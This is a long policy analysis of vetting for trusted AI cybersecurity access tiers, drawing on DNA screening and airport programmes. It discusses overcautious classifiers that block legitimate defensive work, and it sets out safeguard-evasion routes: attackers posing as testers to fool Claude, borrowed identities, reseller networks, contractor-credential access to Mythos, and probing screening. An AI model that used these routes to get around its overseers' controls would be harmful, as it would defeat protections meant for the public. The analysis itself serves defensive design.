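An applicant's description of their security work proves almost nothing on its own, because an attacker can write a convincing one, probably with a model's help.

Honest applicants may describe their purpose badly. DNA firms told Carter and colleagues that customers asked to explain an order often write just "research purposes". Detailed answers can be hard for the reviewer to understand. At one workshop, a participant with a doctorate in biomedical engineering had to judge orders involving several unrelated organisms and came away with more sympathy for professional reviewers. Security work is similarly varied, and someone who knows web applications well may be unable to tell whether a project on industrial controllers makes sense.

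The forms that Carter and colleagues describe therefore supplement the customer's account with a signature from someone in the same institution who oversees biological risk. If that person has reviewed and approved the work, the DNA firm does not need to assess it independently. Anthropic similarly asks red teams to confirm that a person with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Such confirmation is more informative than a statement of purpose because it involves a second person, although the applicant supplies it and the second person may be a colleague.

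An early draft of the DNA form required such a signature from every established institution. The drafters dropped the requirement after hearing that some highly reputable laboratories had no formal approval process. Independent security researchers usually have no one to sign for them either. Describing confidential work truthfully can also be a burden, because it may reveal who the client is and what worries them.

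A stated purpose becomes more useful after approval, because the company can compare it with the user's activity logs. The logs might show, for example, that someone who applied to analyse malware has spent a month attacking payment systems.

### Security controls and staff background checks

The security controls that organisations attest to, such as phishing-resistant sign-in, protect an honest organisation's access from thieves. They are not evidence that the organisation is honest, because a competent criminal group may also have excellent security.

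An attestation is self-reported, like an entry in the register of company owners. An AI company can enforce a requirement where it controls the technology. Anthropic, for example, requires organisations in the higher tiers to turn off API keys, and it keeps a workspace on its developer platform inactive until the workspace's settings comply. It has no similar way to check whether an applicant manages its staff's laptops or limits their network traffic. These requirements are hardest for small organisations without dedicated IT staff, including many that most need help with security.

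Applicants for the two higher tiers also attest that they run background checks on staff. This is the only requirement aimed directly at a person's past conduct, but Anthropic's help page does not specify which records the employer must search or what should disqualify someone. The check works only if the employer takes it seriously. Findley and colleagues cite a 2011 survey by the British regulator in which more than half of banks had failed to make the extra checks required for high-risk customers, with some explaining that the customers were "very nice".

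PreCheck's search of criminal, immigration and intelligence records is more direct. The TSA does not need to assess competence, because a passenger needs no skill, and it has little interest in why someone is travelling. It looks for known reasons to distrust them. Past conduct is some guide to future conduct, so a record of violence or terrorist contacts is evidence about intent. A clean record is weaker evidence, since it may only mean that the person has not yet done anything or that no one noticed.

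The TSA does not make this check on everyone who gets lighter screening. GAO notes that the lists of trusted travellers include Department of Defense and TSA employees, who qualify through their jobs. Under a scheme called Managed Inclusion, the TSA also selected passengers at random at the airport, watched them for suspicious behaviour, and used dogs or swabs to test for traces of explosives. For these passengers, it relied on what they were doing and carrying that day instead of evidence about their past.

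AI companies are least able to copy the airport check that comes closest to predicting intent. They cannot search intelligence files, and a criminal records check would miss most hackers, because few are ever convicted. It would also exclude some people with old convictions who now do honest security work.

### What the checks reveal about intent

The last column of this table shows how much trouble each check would cause an impostor.

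| Check | Main value | Evidence about intent | What a false application would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Identity document and selfie** | Identity | None, apart from watchlist matches | A convincing fake or a willing stand-in |
| **Business registration** | Existence of an organisation | None | A shell company and, for small testing firms, a year's wait |
| **Professional evidence** | Competence | Weak, but better with a long history of responsible reports | Real skill, a recruited expert or borrowed credentials |
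| **Stated purpose** | A statement to compare with later use | Very weak | A plausible paragraph |
| **Attested security controls** | Protection against stolen access | None | Decent security or a lie |
| **Staff background checks** | No known record of wrongdoing | Some | A clean record or a careless employer |

None of these checks justifies much confidence that an applicant means no harm. Most of them create accountability or make lying harder, and the case for vetting has to rest mainly on those effects.

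### The case for accountability

An attacker deciding whether to apply can weigh the likely gain against the cost and the risk:

**Expected gain = p × (G − q × L) − C**

Here p is the chance of admission, G the value of the access, q the chance that someone traces the misuse to the applicant, L what the applicant then loses, and C the cost of applying. As an invented example, suppose that p is 10%, G is $50,000 and C is $1,000. If nobody can trace the misuse, the expected gain is $4,000, so it pays to apply. If q is 20% and L is $300,000 in fines, lost earnings and legal costs, the applicant should expect to lose $2,000. A check can therefore deter attackers without detecting any.

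A company could instead deter this attacker by raising the cost of applying above $5,000, but honest applicants would have to pay too, and a small testing firm might give up before a criminal group did. With identity checks, honest users lose some privacy and have to trust the company to protect their documents, but the risk of being traced falls almost entirely on people who misuse the model. This is the best argument for identity checks, and it holds even if they cannot predict anyone's behaviour.

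In the worked example, deterrence would reduce the share of attackers who apply. If that share fell from 25% to 10%, attackers' overall success rate would fall from 3.8% to about 3.3%, even with no improvement in vetting. Deterring applicants also helped in RAND's airport model.

Supporters of DNA screening make the same argument. GEN's open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (June 2026) argues that records of orders would let investigators trace a threat that had evaded screening, and that knowing this deters misuse. The US guidance of 2010 told firms to keep customer and screening records for eight years, because prosecutors have that long to bring a charge of illegally possessing biological agents. The 2023 version shortened the minimum to three years. An AI company should likewise base its retention period on how long an intrusion may go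 unnoticed and how long prosecutors have to act.

Verified identity also makes a ban harder to evade. Without it, a banned user needs only a new email address to return. Under OpenAI's 2025 rule, each identity document could verify one organisation every 90 days, so an attacker who kept losing accounts could verify only about four new organisations a year with the same document.

A ban by one company does not stop an attacker from applying to another. DNA suppliers have the same problem, and in 2010 some commenters on the US guidance wanted a shared list of approved customers. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* reports that the government declined because suppliers would have had to share their customer lists and update them too often. Ten years later, respondents to another consultation asked the government for lists of both approved and restricted customers.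 A shared list of people banned for serious misuse would be shorter and easier to maintain than a list of everyone approved. It would need an appeals process, because one company's mistake could shut someone out of all of them.

The deterrent effect of an identity check depends on q, the chance that the attacker is traced. If the attacker in the example uses someone else's identity and q falls to 1%, the expected gain rises to $3,700, almost as much as with no identity check. A hacker who works for a hostile government may face no penalty even if investigators identify them. The company may also never learn of the misuse. If the user's organisation is exempt from Anthropic's data retention, an investigator would have to rely on that organisation's own logs.

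Accountability is therefore enough to justify identity and registration checks for a tier like Defense Access, where the checks are cheap and many potential abusers are individuals with something to lose. It is a poor reason to relax safeguards on the most dangerous work, because it has the least effect on the states and organised groups that could do the most damage.

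## Setting the bar: wrongly refused and wrongly admitted users

The usual checks don't prove that an applicant means no harm, so a company must decide how much evidence is enough. A stricter standard keeps out more attackers but also more defenders. Because attackers are rare among applicants, even a fairly accurate check turns away far more defenders than attackers.

### A notional pool of 100,000 applicants

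Suppose 100,000 people apply for a trusted tier and 50 of them are malicious, a base rate of 0.05%. Vetting rejects 90% of the malicious applicants and 10% of the honest ones.

| | Refused | Admitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Malicious** | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| **Honest** | 9,995 | 89,955 | 99,950 |
| **Total** | 10,040 | 89,960 | 100,000 |

Only 45 of the 10,040 refusals are correct, so someone searching the refused applications for attackers would have to read about 223 to find each one. The check is still useful because it cuts the share of malicious people from 1 in 2,000 applicants to about 1 in 18,000 admitted users.

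More than 99% of the rejected applicants in this example are honest, so a refusal is very weak evidence against anyone. If AI companies ever share a list of people banned for misuse, they should leave rejected applicants off it.

Airports face the same trade-off. The Congressional Research Service warned in 2014 that false alarms misdirect limited screening resources, but that efforts to reduce them could leave gaps in detection.

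### When the check pays for itself

Let B be the value lost when a company refuses an honest user, and C the expected cost of admitting a malicious one. Compared with admitting everybody, the check in the example avoids 45 malicious admissions and loses 9,995 honest ones. It pays if:

**45 × C > 9,995 × B, or C > 222 × B**

The general rule, where b is the base rate, d the share of malicious applicants rejected and f the share of honest applicants rejected, is:

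**C / B > (f / d) × (1 − b) / b**

B is the benefit the tier adds beyond the default service and other available tools, including the benefit to everyone who installs a fix the user writes. C is the harm an attacker does beyond what they could have done without the tier.

If B is $2,000, the check is worthwhile when C exceeds about $444,000. In the invented figures used earlier to estimate the harm a restriction prevents, an unrestricted model added $160,000 of expected damage to each attack by a criminal group and $2 million to each attack by a state. The check would be worthwhile if the 50 attackers worked for states. If they were criminal groups, it would be worthwhile only if each made at least three attacks.

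The company could instead close the tier, which would keep out the last five attackers but also the 89,955 honest users. Closing is better than checking once C exceeds about 18,000 × B. When C is between 222 × B and about 18,000 × B, the check is better than either admitting everyone or admitting no one.

The lower threshold depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Malicious users admitted | Honest users refused | Correct refusals | Check pays if C/B exceeds |
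|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9,995 | 0.45% | 222 |
| 500 malicious applicants | 50 | 9,950 | 4.3% | 22 |
| 5 malicious applicants | 0.5 | 10,000 | 0.04% | 2,222 |
| Check rejects 2% of honest applicants | 5 | 1,999 | 2.2% | 44 |
| Check rejects 50% of malicious applicants | 25 | 9,995 | 0.25% | 400 |

A company cannot observe its base rate directly, so it should work through several rather than trust one estimate.

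### Choosing a point on the ROC curve

If reviewers score each application, they can reject more attackers by raising the pass mark, but they will reject more honest applicants too. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of attackers rejected against the share of honest applicants rejected at every possible pass mark. A check that can't tell the two groups apart rejects both at the same rate, so its curve is a straight diagonal line. The better the check, the closer its curve bends towards the corner that represents rejecting every attacker and no honest applicants.

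The next table gives five points on an invented curve for the same 100,000 applicants. The last column shows, for each step up in strictness, how many more honest people are refused for every additional attacker kept out.

| Pass mark | Honest applicants rejected | Malicious applicants rejected | Honest people refused per extra attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Very low** | 1% | 50% | 40 |
| **Low** | 3% | 70% | 200 |
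| **Medium** | 10% | 90% | 700 |
| **High** | 25% | 97% | 4,300 |
| **Very high** | 50% | 99.5% | 20,000 |

The company should keep raising the pass mark while the number in the last column is below C/B. On a smooth curve, the best point is where the slope equals (B/C) × (1 − b)/b.

The medium pass mark, used in the first example, beats having no check once C/B exceeds 222. But if C/B is 300, the low pass mark is better still, because moving from low to medium refuses 700 more honest people for each extra attacker it stops. A company that compares its check only with having no check can easily end up too strict.

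A higher tier usually warrants a stricter pass mark because it unlocks more dangerous work, which raises C. If C/B is 300 for a tier that covers malware analysis and 5,000 for one that covers attacks on power grids, the first should use the low pass mark and the second the high one, even though the high one rejects a quarter of honest applicants. B may rise as well, since a professional red team gains more from the higher tier than a casual user would, so C/B has to be estimated separately for each tier. Attackers may also prefer the higher tier, which would raise its base rate and be another reason for a stricter pass mark.

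Asking for more evidence can work better than raising the pass mark, because it can reduce wrongful admissions without increasing wrongful refusals. More accurate vetting also improved the results in RAND's airport model. Anthropic's extra requirements for Red Team Access may help in the same way if they distinguish honest testers from criminals, but not if they merely favour applicants with more paperwork.

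AI models and request classifiers have ROC curves too. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that in cyber-related coding tests, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also wrongly refused more legitimate ones, which looks like a move along a curve. The change from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 5 looks more like a shift to a better curve. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, its classifiers caught nearly as many harmful requests as Fable 5's and blocked significantly fewer defensive coding tasks. To measure how often defensive work was blocked, Anthropic sampled security-related traffic from older models and had an AI grader pick out the purely defensive sessions. The grader judged what users asked for, so an attacker's routine debugging could count as defensive.

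### Mistakes about people and mistakes about requests

Vetting mistakes and request classifier mistakes have different base rates and different consequences. A wrongly rejected defender loses the tier for every task until a later application succeeds. A classifier's mistake affects one request or session, and often means that a weaker model handles the work. The gap between the models can be large in security work. In Anthropic's cyber tests of Fable 5.1, the classifiers fired so consistently that the model performed almost the same as the older Opus 4.8, which takes over blocked requests.

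Small classifier errors also add up over many requests. If a classifier had an independent 1% chance of wrongly blocking each request, a user who made 50 requests would have about a 40% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once. Long automated tasks are especially likely to be wrongly blocked because they involve many steps and a lot of text that the user did not write.

Users whose requests are wrongly flagged can end up wrongly restricted. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), repeated flags in Codex could lead OpenAI to send all of an account's requests to a less capable model until the user joined the trusted access programme or the restriction lapsed. A developer whose ordinary work resembles an attack is more likely to be restricted this way than one who rarely works on security.

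The remedies also differ. Honest applicants whose documents reviewers reject need more careful vetting, while approved users whose work the classifier keeps blocking need a better classifier. If vetting admits 90% of honest applicants and the classifiers allow 95% of their jobs, only about 86% of honest jobs get through. A company that measures only one of these rates will underestimate how much honest work it turns away.

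### How often safeguards block legitimate work

No published figure gives the share of legitimate security work that current safeguards block. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. As The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, this figure includes correct blocks, so it puts an upper limit on total disruption but does not measure false positives. Because it is an average across all users, it could also stay below 5% even if security work made up 4% of sessions and the safeguards interrupted all of it.

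Security staff fared worse than the average suggests. According to SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force security group, complained that Fable 5 rejected anything even loosely related to security, including a request to read a blog post. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests in which Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test. That result covers all its safeguards, including those for biology.

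Other published rates measure wrongly refused prompts rather than wrongly refused users. The Opus 5 system card reports that the model wrongly refused 0.09% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects when developers accessed it directly. But these tests left out the real-time classifiers, which cause many of the blocks that users complain about.

Companies also define false positives more narrowly than users do. Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the classifier is not meant to block that use. Its benign category includes log analysis and taking malware apart to see how it works, so a block on either is probably a false positive. But the classifiers are meant to block penetration testing by default, so Anthropic's count leaves out honest testers who are blocked and wrongly treated as threats.

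Anthropic has since loosened several safeguards. It expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's, according to SecurityWeek. Part of the reduction comes from the policy on source code. Fable 5.1 later adopted the same policy but still blocked more defensive tasks than Opus 5. Complaints may have hastened these changes, but Anthropic had already promised at Fable 5's launch to reduce false positives.

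The trend goes both ways, because Anthropic tightens safeguards as models become more capable. In September 2026, Opus 5.5 flagged a session run by the German security blogger Sebastian van de Meer, who had no offensive work in mind, and passed it to Opus 4.8. According to the notice he received, Opus 5.5 had stronger safeguards because it was more capable, and these could flag work unrelated to security. Van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, suggests that something the model had read, such as a file or a search result, may have set off the classifier. He had met similar blocks while tracing a bug in the FreeBSD operating system. He applied for vetted access the same day, submitting a photo identity document, a description of his work, and links to his blog and public profiles. He supports the restriction and writes that he would have worried more if it did not exist.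 His account illustrates how a wrongful block can happen, but it does not establish how common such blocks are.

In its published guidance, OpenAI says only that its systems may "occasionally" flag legitimate work. In *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*, Vaughan (2026) found dozens of reports of false positives in Codex's public issue tracker. According to Vaughan, the defensive tasks that set off the classifier included checking how a system stores its passwords and keys, and assessing a published flaw in a software component. Nobody can calculate a false-positive rate from these reports without knowing how many people did the same work uninterrupted.

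Even less information is available about vetting errors. Neither company's guidance for applicants gives its refusal rate, so the 10% in the example remains a guess. OpenAI does acknowledge one error, a technical fault in its verification process. It removed access from the affected individual users of Daybreak Blue and asked them to reapply, without guaranteeing that they would get their access back.

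### How wrongful refusals weaken security

When a company wrongly refuses a defender, flaws that the defender would have fixed may stay open to attackers. Wrongful refusals can therefore weaken security as well as inconvenience users, and a company that counts only the inconvenience will set the bar for access too high.

Some defenders switch tools when they are refused. *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to look for simple vulnerabilities in his own project. It found one that he could fix with a single line, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He finished the job with GLM-5.3, a downloadable model. The block was at odds with Anthropic's usage policy, which expressly allows people to test systems they own. This is one person's account, and he did not say which Claude model he used, but his post received more than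 500 points on the technology forum Hacker News.

In that case the work still got done, though it took longer. Anthropic lost a customer and the chance to learn from that customer's work. A company that monitors its users can see what honest security work looks like and use those examples to improve its classifiers, but it learns nothing from people who run another model on their own machines.

Other defenders may stop applying, which changes the pool of applicants. Suppose the process puts off half the honest people in the example and all 50 attackers persist. The base rate doubles to about 0.1%, and the check is now worthwhile when C exceeds 111 × B instead of 222 × B. The company could conclude that its strictness had become more justified, when it had driven away almost 50,000 honest users. It should therefore track abandoned applications as well as refusals.

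### The case for accepting many refusals

A single attacker may do more damage than thousands of refused defenders could prevent. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) makes this argument about biological weapons. Because misuse could be catastrophic, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. Refining the classifier that blocked these questions before launch would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. In August, about two months after launch, Anthropic introduced a retrained classifier that reduced biology-related blocks by about 85% in its tests. It still blocked professional research that could also help an attacker.

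The argument also applies to the worst cyberattacks, even if most attackers do little harm. Suppose one in a hundred malicious users would cause $1 billion of extra damage and the rest none. C, the average extra damage per malicious user, would then be $10 million. With B at $2,000, C/B is 5,000, and at that ratio the invented ROC curve supports the high pass mark.

Wrong refusals are also easier to reverse than wrong admissions. A company can admit a wrongly refused defender later, perhaps after some harm has occurred, but it cannot take back an exploit that an attacker has copied. It therefore makes sense to start strict and loosen the bar later, provided that somebody is responsible for loosening it.

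But admitting honest users can also have rare, extreme benefits. If one honest user in 10,000 would find and fix a flaw that would otherwise cause $1 billion of damage, B rises to about $102,000 and the ratio falls to 98. The best pass mark then drops from high to very low. Counting catastrophic misuse while valuing defenders only by their average day's work therefore biases the result toward a high pass mark.

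The argument also stops supporting vetting if the assumed damage is high enough. If every malicious user would cause $1 billion of damage and B were still $2,000, C/B would be 500,000, and the damage from the five attackers who pass the medium check would exceed the benefit from all the honest users. It would then be more sensible to close the tier, or let only the company's own staff operate the model, than to keep the tier open with a longer application form.

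### Unequal exclusion

An average rejection rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 80,000 honest applicants come from established firms and about 20,000 are independent researchers or come from small firms. If vetting rejects 5% of the first group and 30% of the second, the overall rate is about 10%, but the second group receives 60% of the wrongful refusals despite making up only a fifth of the honest applicants. A company should therefore publish rates by type of applicant and by country, or at least calculate them internally.

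Some exclusions are written into the rules, so they will not appear in a refusal rate. Anthropic offers Red Team Access only to organisations on its Enterprise plan or its developer platform, which excludes companies on the cheaper Team plan unless they switch. A consultant who works alone cannot meet the two-tester rule for smaller firms, so they can qualify only with a credential in the firm's name, such as a recent credit for a published vulnerability.

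OpenAI cannot approve people in regions where Daybreak is unavailable, however good their evidence. Individual users need a certified hardware key, and OpenAI's instructions exclude two key models by name. People with employer-managed accounts cannot turn on the required security setting, so they have to get access through their employer. Anyone who later falls short of the security requirements can lose approval and may have to verify their identity again.

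These rules have some justification, since hardware keys make accounts harder to steal and a company may have no reliable way to check identity documents from some countries. But they screen people by where they live and how they work, which reveals little about whether they mean harm. A lone researcher may look for flaws in small open-source projects that large security firms have no contract to examine. If so, B is higher for some of the people the rules exclude than for an additional employee of a large firm.

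### Appeals and redress

Aviation security has a formal procedure for travellers wrongly identified as threats. US laws passed in 2004 and 2007 required the government to create it and to correct mistaken records. The Congressional Research Service describes the resulting programme, DHS TRIP. Travellers complain online or by post, supply supporting documents and receive a number to track the case. If the problem was a shared name, the Department of Homeland Security explains how to avoid it in future, for instance by showing the department's letter at check-in. Travellers who disagree with the outcome can appeal.

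| Decision | What the person can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Mistaken watchlist match** | Complain through DHS TRIP, then appeal | Courts cannot review most Secure Flight decisions |
| **PreCheck refusal** | Give notice of an appeal within 30 days and send certified records | The $85 fee is not refundable |
| **Anthropic refusal** | Reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence | The help page describes no appeal |
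| **OpenAI refusal** | Try again if the system allows it | Support staff cannot overturn the decision or explain the checks |

DHS TRIP is better than the AI companies' procedures in one important respect, because it treats a complaint as a possible sign of government error. Reapplying puts the burden on the applicant, who may not know what went wrong. But the aviation system has not been a complete success, and as of 2014 the government had not disclosed how much redress reduced false alarms.

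It was also built for a simpler problem. A traveller who shares a name with a suspect can use a birth certificate to prove they are a different person. Many honest people whom an AI company rejects will have supplied accurate information but too little of it, so there is no mistaken record to correct. A second reviewer who looks at the same limited information will probably reach the same conclusion, so these people need another way to qualify, such as a reference from an approved organisation.

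Appeals can be worthwhile even though some attackers will use them. Suppose all 10,040 people who were refused in the first example file an appeal, and a second check, based on new evidence, is as accurate as the first. The second check would admit about 9,000 more honest users and 4.5 more attackers, so the appeal stage is worthwhile as long as C is less than about 2,000 × B. If half the honest applicants give up and every attacker appeals, that limit falls to about 1,000 × B. A tiresome appeals process is therefore riskier as well as less fair, because attackers make up a larger share of the people it admits.

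Reviewing appeals need not be prohibitively expensive. A human check cost $14 in the DNA screening experiment. At that price, reviewing 10,040 appeals would cost about $140,000, or $16 for each honest user admitted. Checking a red team's credentials would take longer, but even at ten times the price, the cost would be about $160 per honest user admitted, well below the $2,000 assumed for B.

A workable appeals procedure would tell applicants which item failed, send the file to a different reviewer and set a deadline for the answer. Telling an applicant that the company could not confirm a certificate would not reveal how it scores applications. For a tier where C/B exceeds 2,000, the company could limit appeals to factual mistakes, such as confusing two firms with similar names. If the company caused the problem, as in OpenAI's verification fault, it should review the affected users first.

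Approved users need a similar remedy for wrongful blocks. OpenAI asks them to contact support with the request ID and a short description of the task. Correcting one block does little for someone whose project triggers the classifier every day, so the company should also record that it has reviewed the project and consider that review if the classifier flags the same work again.

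## How attackers can gain or borrow trusted status

Applicants are vetted once, and an attacker can reach a trusted tier either by passing the vetting or through someone who passed it honestly. Jackson and colleagues identified three ways terrorists could exploit a trusted traveller programme. They could apply and pass the background check, or they could trick or force an honest member into carrying a weapon. A member who joined in good faith could also become a terrorist later, through recruitment or alone.

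More accurate vetting directly blocks only the first route. In the hypothetical pool of 100,000 applicants, vetting admitted 5 attackers and 89,955 honest users. Suppose that each year thieves take over 1 in 10,000 of the honest users' accounts, and 1 in 5,000 honest users starts to misuse or sell access. After a year, that adds about 9 stolen accounts and 18 whose owners misuse or sell access to the attackers' 5, so 27 of the 32 compromised accounts belong to people who were honest when they were vetted. Halving the number of attackers admitted would cut the total by 8%, while halving the thefts would cut it by 14%.

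The rates are invented, but at any rates, thefts and betrayals increase with the number of honest members. Extra honest members help an airport because screeners can spend more of their effort on other passengers. In a trusted tier for AI, an extra honest member mainly gives attackers another account to steal.

### Attackers who pass vetting

Global Entry gives pre-approved travellers faster entry to the United States. An audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG, 2019) found that the border agency had wrongly approved 4 of 111 sampled applicants, or 3.6%. Because the sample was small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. The four were ineligible and potentially high-risk, but the audit measured vetting mistakes, not attacks. A reply to the audit, quoted in Medill (2019), said that none of the four was linked to national security concerns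 and that half qualified for reinstatement.

An attacker could seek access to an AI model through a front company that applies as a security firm, or through a real person who lends their identity. Tom's Hardware relays a report that sellers of unauthorised access to Claude have recruited people in lower-income countries to complete Anthropic's photo identity and selfie checks. Better forgery detection would not stop this, because the document is genuine and the face matches it. A similar black market already existed for iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya, which sold for under $30 each. At a similar price, a borrowed identity would add almost nothing to the cost of applying, and it would lead investigators to the wrong person.

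Someone hired to apply on an attacker's behalf can pass an identity check more easily than an interview about malware analysis. SENTRI, a US programme that gives vetted travellers faster crossings at the Mexican border, requires an in-person interview as well as fingerprints and a background check. An AI company could hold short video interviews with applicants about their past work, at least for individual applicants with little public record. These interviews would cost more than automated checks and would be hard on applicants who are nervous or working in a second language, so they are better reserved for doubtful cases.

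Attackers have also posed as testers without applying for trusted status. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that the Chinese state-sponsored group that misused its coding agent had claimed to be legitimate testers. The deception only had to work on the model. A trusted tier prevents this only if the default safeguards ignore unverified claims.

### Honest holders who are tricked, forced or robbed

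In 1986 Nezar Hindawi hid a time bomb in his girlfriend's hand luggage without her knowledge, a case Jackson and colleagues cite as an example of a duped traveller. Their example of coercion is the Provisional IRA, which forced people with legitimate access to a target to carry weapons through the security cordon.

Background checks cannot catch such carriers, because they are honest. RAND's model therefore limits cuts in screening to 75%, a figure that Jackson and colleagues call arbitrary. They point out that attackers could also choose larger weapons if there were no screening. They thought officers might be better at spotting coerced travellers than at spotting terrorists, because people acting under threat have no training in hiding stress.

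The AI counterpart of Hindawi's girlfriend might be a penetration tester whose client does not own the system they are asked to test. The tester passed vetting honestly and works in good faith, but unknowingly gives the results to a criminal. Anthropic requires someone with authority over the systems to approve each test, but this helps only if the tester confirms that authority independently rather than just accepting the client's signature.

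Stealing an account is simpler. A thief who signs in with a stolen password looks like the honest holder until the requests change, and the company cannot see whether the person is nervous. It therefore has to check who is using the access as well as who applied for it, because even perfect vetting is of little use if people can get lighter treatment without proving that they were approved. Global Entry had a similar weakness. According to Medill, the audit found that airport officers were not verifying Global Entry receipts, which left the programme open to exploitation.

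Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes identity proofing from passkeys. Identity proofing connects a real person to an account and supports the decision to grant access. A passkey, a cryptographic credential that replaces a password, protects the account at each later sign-in.

### Holders who misuse their access later

In May 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) announced the indictment of three US border officers, whom prosecutors accused of letting undocumented people enter the country through their inspection lanes. The alleged conduct illustrates the third route, because the officers had passed the government's own vetting and held more trust than any traveller. Jackson and colleagues cite similar reports from aviation, of federal air marshals allegedly carrying materials through security and of airport workers willing to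 take bribes to put luggage on flights. They note that pilots and some airport workers faced reduced screening or none before any trusted traveller programme existed, so attackers could already exploit trusted people.

Members of trusted traveller programmes have also been caught smuggling. In 2023, border officers caught two SENTRI members with more than 100 pounds of drugs (ADN America, *SENTRI participants caught smuggling drugs across California-Mexico border*, 2023). Such arrests do not show whether the members joined in order to smuggle or were tempted later. Better vetting might have excluded members who joined to smuggle, but not those who turned to smuggling afterwards.

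Data from California's border crossings for the 2011 financial year suggest that SENTRI's members were nevertheless safer than average. Fronteras Desk's *SENTRI Traveler Busted With $1 Million In Meth* gives the figures:

| Violation | SENTRI members | All travellers |
|---|---|---|
| **Marijuana** | 29 | 2,408 |
| **Methamphetamine** | 3 | 611 |
| **Cocaine** | 1 | 422 |
| **Heroin** | None listed | 128 |
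| **Migrant smuggling and other immigration violations** | 3 | 37,273 |

Programme members made up about 10% of those crossing but under 1% of the drug cases. These figures overstate how much less members smuggle, because officers search them less and so miss more of what they carry. But officers would have to be about twelve times worse at catching members to explain the whole gap, so members are probably less likely to smuggle drugs than everyone else.

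The remaining checks caught some of those who smuggled. FreightWaves' *SENTRI registrant arrested for smuggling drugs at California border* describes a 27-year-old member who drove into the SENTRI lane with nearly 300 pounds of marijuana. Officers noticed he seemed nervous and sent him to a second inspection, where colleagues found the drugs.

### Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos in April 2026

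The best-known breach of a restricted cyber model involved an insider. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an outside contractor. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group got in with this person's credentials and had used the model regularly since, though reportedly not for cybersecurity. Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the group guessed the model's web address.

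Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's environment and had no sign that the activity had spread further or affected its own systems. It did not confirm the details, and no harm is known to have resulted.

Nobody in the group needed to apply for access, so the incident does not show that vetting failed. Anthropic had chosen Project Glasswing's members carefully, but a company that evaluated Anthropic's models could reach the same model by another route. The Next Web concludes that restricting a model through suppliers' environments is risky without technical controls. An AI company should therefore treat its contractors, testers and staff as holders of trusted status, and require at least the same account security from them as from customers.

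Detection also seems to have been slow. Two weeks passed between the launch and Bloomberg's report, and Anthropic described its inquiry as a response to such a report. This suggests, but does not prove, that monitoring had not caught the group. Monitoring for cyberattacks could easily miss people who use a security model for ordinary tasks. To catch them, it would also have to flag unfamiliar devices or locations, or a contractor's account doing work unrelated to the contract.

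### Resale and products that pass access on

A willing holder can share access with far more people than a Discord group contains. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but an underground market supplies it there. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* describes accounts for sale on the shopping site Taobao and on Telegram, and "transfer stations" that buy access abroad and redistribute it to users in China. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using such resellers to get around its restrictions. One network ran tens of thousands of accounts at once and spread its requests across different keys and cloud providers, according to Fortune (2026).

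These reports concern ordinary accounts, not trusted tiers. They show that resale can reach an industrial scale when many people want a service they cannot buy directly. Trusted tiers also meet that condition, but access to them is scarcer, and the holder has more to lose by selling it.

Buyers of resold access also take a risk. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers at CISPA, a German information security centre, audited 17 resale services and found that many supplied a different model from the one advertised. A service sold as "Gemini-2.5" scored 37% on a medical test, while the official service scored nearly 84%. Some resellers also harvest their customers' data. An attacker who bought trusted access in this market might get a weaker model and leave a record of the planned attack with the reseller.

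An approved company can also pass on access without thinking of itself as a reseller, by building a product on the model and letting customers write the prompts. OpenAI does not let approved customers embed or proxy their access for outside users. Anthropic requires the name of a company officer who signs off on each service it approves, which gives an identifiable person a reason to ask whether the product works as the application describes.

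### Carnival Booth and the argument against profiling

Attackers can also improve their chances by testing the screening before they act. In the usual example, members of a group take flights without weapons to learn which of them airport screening flags. Chakrabarti and Strauss argued in *Carnival Booth* (2002), a paper for an MIT course, that such probing makes profiling worse than random selection.

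Suppose an airport has enough staff to search 8% of passengers closely. If it picks them all at random, every attacker faces an 8% chance of a close search. If it picks 6% by profile and 2% at random, an attacker who already knows the profile passes them over faces only the 2% chance of a random search. Keeping the profile secret does not stop attackers from learning this, because passengers can tell when officers unpack their bags or question them.

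The effect on the chance of arrest is smaller than those numbers suggest. Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed that a close search catches 75% of attackers and an ordinary one 25%:

- **All random:** 8% × 75% + 92% × 25% = 29%
- **Profile, with an attacker known to be unflagged:** 2% × 75% + 98% × 25% = 26%

The attacker avoids three-quarters of the close searches, but the chance of arrest falls by only three percentage points. (The paper reports a difference of four, but its figures give three.) The profile does better than random selection if it still has more than a 6% chance of flagging the attacker the group sends.

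A person who is not flagged on one flight may still be flagged on the next, because the system ranks passengers against the others on the same flight. Chakrabarti and Strauss therefore simulated 7,000 attacks for each combination of profile quality and number of test flights. The profile became worse than random selection once the group required four unflagged flights before an attack, and it was useless after six. A much more accurate profile made little difference.

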